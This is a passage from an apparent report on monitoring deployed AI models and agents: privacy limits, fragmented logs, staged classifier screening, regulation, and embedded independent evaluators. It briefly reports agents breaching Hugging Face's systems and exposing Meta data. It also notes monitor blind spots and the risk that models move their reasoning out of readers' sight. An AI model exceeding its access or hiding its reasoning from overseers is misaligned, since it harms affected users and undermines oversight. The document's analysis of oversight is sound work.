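Aggregates can still reduce how many conversations staff have to read. If an aggregate identifies a group of 200 suspicious conversations, authorized staff could read 20 of them, or ask the users for permission first. This exposes far fewer people than searching through thousands of random conversations. But it requires a link from the aggregate to the original conversations, which a published table should not contain.

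### An experiment on rare failures

It is still unknown whether a system with a formal privacy guarantee can find rare failures that nobody has listed in advance. The Urania study measured how well its system recovered topics, which are much easier to find than failures, and SHIP's evaluation used predetermined questions.

An experiment on public data could settle much of this question. Researchers would plant 80 kinds of failure in a million conversations, 20 at each of four sizes (10, 50, 200 and 1,000 affected users). One team would search the full conversations. Other teams would see only differentially private results, with guarantees that cover all of a user's conversations at an ε of 1, 3 or 10. None of the teams would know what had been planted, and the system's designers could not add keywords to match. The researchers would then compare how many failures of each size the teams found,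 count the false discoveries caused by noise, and attack the published results to test the privacy protection in practice.

If the team with full access found 15 of the 20 failures affecting 200 users and a team working at an ε of 1 found 14, detection would be compatible with a strong privacy guarantee at that scale. If the second team found only two, the researchers should repeat the test with ten times as many conversations and ten times as many users affected by each failure. The privacy cut-offs would stay the same, so many more of the failures should pass them. If the team still missed most of them, the problem would probably be how the system groups and labels conversations, which better methods might fix without weakening the guarantee. A developer would then have to repeat the experiment on its own traffic, since public chats differ from the conversations it needs to monitor.

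## Who can see enough to monitor, and who checks the monitoring

All of these privacy techniques have to run on real conversations, which few people outside the companies that serve the models have. Even inside those companies, nobody sees everything. How much someone needs to see depends on the question they are trying to answer. An investigator can tell from the reply alone whether the pharmacy's assistant warned its customer. But to find out whether the model overlooked the warfarin or never received that part of the message, the investigator needs the exact text that the pharmacy's software sent to the model.

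| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results and the model's internal states; conversations in its own apps; business customers' traffic if the contract allows it | What a customer's software did with an answer, or what happened to the person afterwards |
| Cloud host | Which model version ran, when and with what settings; sometimes the text | Who the user is and what the product is meant to do |
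| Deployer | Its own instructions to the model, customer accounts and final decisions | The model's training and internal states, or how it fails for other customers |
| User | What they meant, what the system answered and what happened next | The deployer's instructions, the tool calls, and whether other people had the same problem |
| Outside researcher | Published models and reports, their own test conversations, and chats that users donate | Live traffic, unless a company grants access |

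The developer knows most about the model, while the user knows most about the outcome, and they seldom share any information beyond the conversation itself. A developer that sells access to other businesses may not even see the conversation. Bommasani and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on customer reports.

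### One refusal, three logs

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. The records of this work are spread across companies that don't share them, so a failure can go unnoticed.

The bank builds its agent on a model rented from a developer. To protect applicants, the bank gives the model application numbers instead of names. Applicants authorise the credit check on a credit agency's website, and the agency sends the agent a file with a reference number but no name. One morning the agent handles two applications at once and swaps their credit files.

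| Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bank | Application 4471, from a nurse born in 1991: refused because of an unpaid loan |
| Developer | For application 4471, the agent read credit file C-88, found an unpaid loan and recommended refusal |
| Credit agency | File C-88, which belongs to a builder born in 1961, sent on request |

The bank refused a nurse because of a builder's debt, but only someone with the bank's, the developer's and the agency's logs can see this. Each entry looks normal on its own. The bank and the developer together know that the refusal relied on file C-88, but not whose file it is. The developer and the agency know that C-88 belongs to a builder, but not who made application 4471. The bank and the agency know who both people are, but not which file the agent used for which application.

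The nurse may suspect a mistake, because she knows she has no unpaid loan. But she can't tell which company made it, and she may just apply to another bank. The builder got an account because of the nurse's clean record and has no reason to complain.

Joining the logs would be easier if every company recorded an agent's work the same way. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format, with built-in privacy protections, that covers which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. An identifier that follows the agent from one company to the next would also help, but Rao and colleagues report that such identifiers are not yet standardised. Even with both, pooling the logs would put names, debts and the model's text in one place, which the bank had set up the process to avoid.

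As a narrower fix, the agency could attach a scrambled code made from the person's name and date of birth, and the bank could compare it with its own code for the application. That would catch the swap without pooling any logs. But someone would have to anticipate swapped files to add this check, while a joined log can also reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated.

### What agents add to the cost

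A chatbot exchange is a question and an answer, while an agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task. More of those actions now have direct effects. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that edit files, run code or make financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

Logging all of this can be expensive. A language model doesn't remember earlier steps, so in a simple design the agent's software sends it the whole record before each action. Suppose an application takes 200 steps and each step adds 500 words. The complete record is 100,000 words long, but a bank that stores everything it sends to the model at every step will store about 10 million words, a hundred times as many. At 5,000 applications a day, the bank will store 50 billion words daily. Storing only what each step adds avoids the repetition, but an investigator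 then has to reconstruct the input the model received when it made a mistake.

False alarms multiply similarly. If an automated check wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it will flag at least one action in about 18% of harmless 200-step tasks. The bank would have to look into about 900 applications a day, which would occupy about 19 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per application. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer has to tell a defensible judgement about a client from a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill in sorting alerts. They also report that 71% of staff in cybersecurity monitoring centres, where teams have dealt with large numbers of alerts for years, experience burnout.

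Slow review also lets damage continue. In March 2026, an agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to the same article.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents heavily and others lightly, and that they stop trying to log every step. They cite network security, where teams learned to record perhaps one in every 1,000 packets. For agents, the choice of what to sample matters a great deal. If the bank, the developer and the credit agency each kept a random tenth of their log entries, the chance that all three entries about the nurse were kept would be one in 1,000. If they all kept every entry for the same random tenth of applications, the chance would be one in ten, with the same amount of storage. But all three would have to agree on which applications to keep, so they would need a shared identifier.

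Sorting agents by risk also has a weakness, because it happens before anyone knows how people will use the agents. For example, an agent that summarises meeting notes may seem harmless, but a manager could later use the summaries to decide whom to dismiss.

### Screening in stages

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for policy violations as it produces them, once added about 23% to the computing power needed to run the model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company has cut this to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the first check flags.

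The arithmetic is simple:

extra cost = cost of the light check + share passed on × cost of the full check

As a hypothetical example, if the light check uses 0.5% as much compute as running the model, the full check uses 23%, and the light check sends 2% of the traffic to the full check, then monitoring adds 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or 0.96%, to the compute needed. The savings are so large because almost all of the traffic never reaches the full check.

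Some real cases will also never reach the full check. If the light check flags 90% of real cases and the full check recognises 90% of those flagged, the system catches 81%. Improving the full check can't recover the 10% that the light check misses, which may consist largely of one kind of failure. Staged screening therefore suits failures that leave an early sign that takes little compute to detect, and a team that relies on it should also send a small random share of unflagged traffic to the full check. Sending 1% would add about 0.23% to the cost in this example. Staged screening doesn't reduce human reviewers' work unless the full check also raises fewer false alarms.

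Efficient screening doesn't help if the evidence becomes harder to interpret. Many monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, academia and nonprofit groups about whether such evidence will last. Its report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that reading this reasoning, along with other current methods, largely works for today's models but depends on features that may not survive further development. Experts disagreed about whether future models will do most of their reasoning in internal states that people can't read. AISI also warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that make oversight possible, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing. These findings are a forecast based on expert opinion and a literature review.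 AISI reports that developers can still take steps to preserve their current ability to oversee models.

### Models that anyone can run

The bank could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. It would then have the model's log as well as its own, and would need only the agency's log to discover the swapped files. A deployer that runs an open-weight model may therefore see more than it would with a rented one. But open-weight models escape central monitoring, because a downloaded copy doesn't need to send anything back to the developer. The developer can't count the people who use the model, notice a rising failure rate or tell whether someone has modified the copy.

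Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies, which can monitor their own traffic like any other host. That traffic may be a reasonable guide to ordinary mistakes on private machines, such as bad medical advice, though Williams and colleagues found that the software around a model can change its failure rates considerably. It is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because people with something to hide have a reason to avoid a host that keeps records.

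Download counts show interest in a model but are poor evidence of how much it is used, because one download may end up in a product with a million customers and one company's servers may download the same file a thousand times. Watermarking a model's output so that others can trace it has not solved the problem. South and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that watermarks are not reliable enough to establish who is accountable. Surveys, incident reports and public collections of donated chats, such as WildChat, provide some evidence about use, with the biases already described.

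Published weights let outsiders study a model as closely as its developer can. In their trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, Kirk and colleagues could alter the internal activity of Llama 3.1 because Meta had published its weights. They could not have done that with ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about how an open-weight model might fail but very little about how often it does, while the developer of a closed model is in roughly the opposite position.

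### Who should have to monitor

Rao and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues match other problems in risk management to the organisations best placed to deal with them, but do not cover this question.

One argument for making developers responsible for monitoring is that they can see rare failures across many customers. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 applications would reach a bank with 5,000 applications a day about once every 20 days, and staff would probably dismiss it as a fluke. If 200 similar companies used the same model, the developer could see ten cases a day. The developer is also the only one who can retrain the model, and a fix helps all 200 customers at once. But the developer would be judging its own product, it often lacks the context to recognise a failure, and its contracts with business customers may stop it from looking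 at all.

Deployers know the context in which a model is used. A failure in a bank differs from a failure in a hospital, which is why Rao and colleagues describe monitoring as specific to each use. The deployer also decides what the agent may do and can switch it off. But a small pharmacy has neither the money nor the staff to monitor a frontier model, and it can't inspect the model even if it finds something wrong.

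A regulator has no product to defend and, with the right powers, could order all three companies in the bank's case to hand over their logs, but it would first have to know there was something to ask about. Checking that companies monitor properly is a more realistic job for a regulator than examining a million applications a day.

It makes the most sense for each company to monitor for the faults it can fix. Developers should look for faults in the model that recur across customers, and deployers should look for faults in their own products. The company that assembled the system should make sure that someone can combine the records from its components, because it chose the suppliers and can require access to their logs in its contracts. This works better for a large bank than for a small pharmacy, which has to accept whatever terms the developer offers. When companies share responsibility,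 each may also assume that another is monitoring, so the contract should name who investigates first.

The EU AI Act divides the work along similar lines. The provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for monitoring it after release, and collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider of risks, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The bank's agent counts as high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness. The bank is then both provider and deployer, because it built the agent for its own use. The developer of the underlying model must give the bank technical documentation, but the Act does not explicitly require the developer to share its logs of the agent's work.

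Deployers must keep only the logs "under their control", which would exclude two of the three in the bank's case. A bank can also meet its monitoring duty as a deployer by following existing rules on bank governance, many of which supervisors wrote for other kinds of risk. Because the EU has postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, most of this will have little practical effect before December 2027.

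Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, and track serious incidents. These duties also cover open-weight models in the same category, so a developer may have to track incidents involving a model whose use it cannot see.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that monitors well may look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose one developer's assistant gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and its monitor detects 90% of those cases. A rival's assistant gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 100,000, and its monitor detects 20% of them. If both publish what they find, the first developer reports 9 cases per 100,000 conversations and the rival reports 4. Customers would choose the more dangerous product, and lawyers would have more material to use against the safer one. A developer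 that understands this may decide to publish nothing or to monitor less thoroughly.

Rao and colleagues also found that competition works against oversight, and that organisations give low priority to transparency with the rest of the field. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy too, since training details can help a rival and details of how a monitor works can help people misuse the model. Outsiders struggle to tell these reasons from a wish to avoid embarrassment, because in each case the published report simply leaves the information out.

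*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, but the indicators and the companies had changed, so the fall doesn't prove that any one developer became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about subjects including training data, computing power, and the use and impact of models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, so commercial pressure doesn't make disclosure impossible. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by describing a poor monitoring programme in detail.

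### Outsiders inside the companies

One way to deal with secrecy is to let a few outsiders see the evidence in confidence. In September 2026, chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed their companies to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share reasoned conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had already tried a smaller version over the summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine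 how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but that the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's terms at Anthropic, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes most of Apollo's.

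| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Two people, 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Access | Office space, company hardware, and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site |
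| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to in substance | OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |

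Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators and offers METR its best terms. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother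 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

For monitoring deployed systems, what the assessors examine matters even more than these restrictions. OpenAI's initial assessments cover models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, while Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI applies late in training. At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, which protects users but makes it hard for METR to check whether the company's graders label conversations correctly. Neither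 programme, as announced, seems designed to find out how well a developer detects failures when the public uses its products.

In a study of another subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR reached conclusions that no outsider could have drawn from the company's public August risk report alone. The study ran from mid-August to late October and was separate from the embedded programme. METR had Anthropic's internal data, interviews with employees and a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating, according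 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR could still publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the full 61-page report went to the company, and the public could not tell whether the summary left anything out.

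Access is also of limited use without enough time. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. The bank's reviewers had the same problem, but the researchers had less time to deal with it.

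The companies also choose who examines them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking to approve whole reports. Even an evaluator whose contract lets it publish freely has a reason to be tactful if it needs the developer's permission to return next year.

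Money can create the same pressure. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free compute to run them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A levy on all frontier developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but developers would still control access unless the law also gave evaluators a right to enter.

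### What it would take to check a claim

Suppose a developer announces that it continuously monitors its assistant for dangerous medical advice. An outsider can't test this claim, because almost any monitoring would make it true. A testable claim would be that the monitor detects, within a day, at least 90% of the drug interactions the assistant misses in consumer chats.

The outsider would then need an inventory of the assistant's traffic that shows which parts the monitor covers. If a monitor covers only half of the conversations and catches 90% of the failures in that half, it finds only 45% of all failures, assuming failures are equally common in the other half. The inventory would contain only totals, so the developer could share it without exposing anyone's chats.

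To test recall, the evaluator could plant conversations that contain missed interactions, without telling the monitoring team which ones. If the monitor finds all of the first 29, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its recall on cases like these is above 90%. If it finds only 80 out of 100, the developer's claim is almost certainly wrong, because a monitor with 90% recall would do that badly about 0.2% of the time. The evaluator should write the cases, since a developer will tend to write cases that its monitor already catches.

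Planted cases can't show how the monitor handles the variety of real ones, so the evaluator also needs real conversations that it has chosen itself, including some the monitor did not flag. If users had agreed, clinicians working for the evaluator could label these conversations on the developer's premises and take away only the counts. This seems compatible with most of the reasons for restricting access to customer data.

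The evaluator must also be able to track what happens to an alert after the monitor raises it. OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, and expert testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o before its release. In both cases, the response was weaker than the detection. An evaluator could review a sample of 50 past alerts to see how long each one waited, who decided what to do and whether the fix worked. This would reveal problems that testing a classifier cannot.

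Finally, the evaluator has to be free to publish the result along with a list of what it asked for and did not get. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a useful precedent. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The evaluator would also have to repeat the check after major changes to the model or the monitor.
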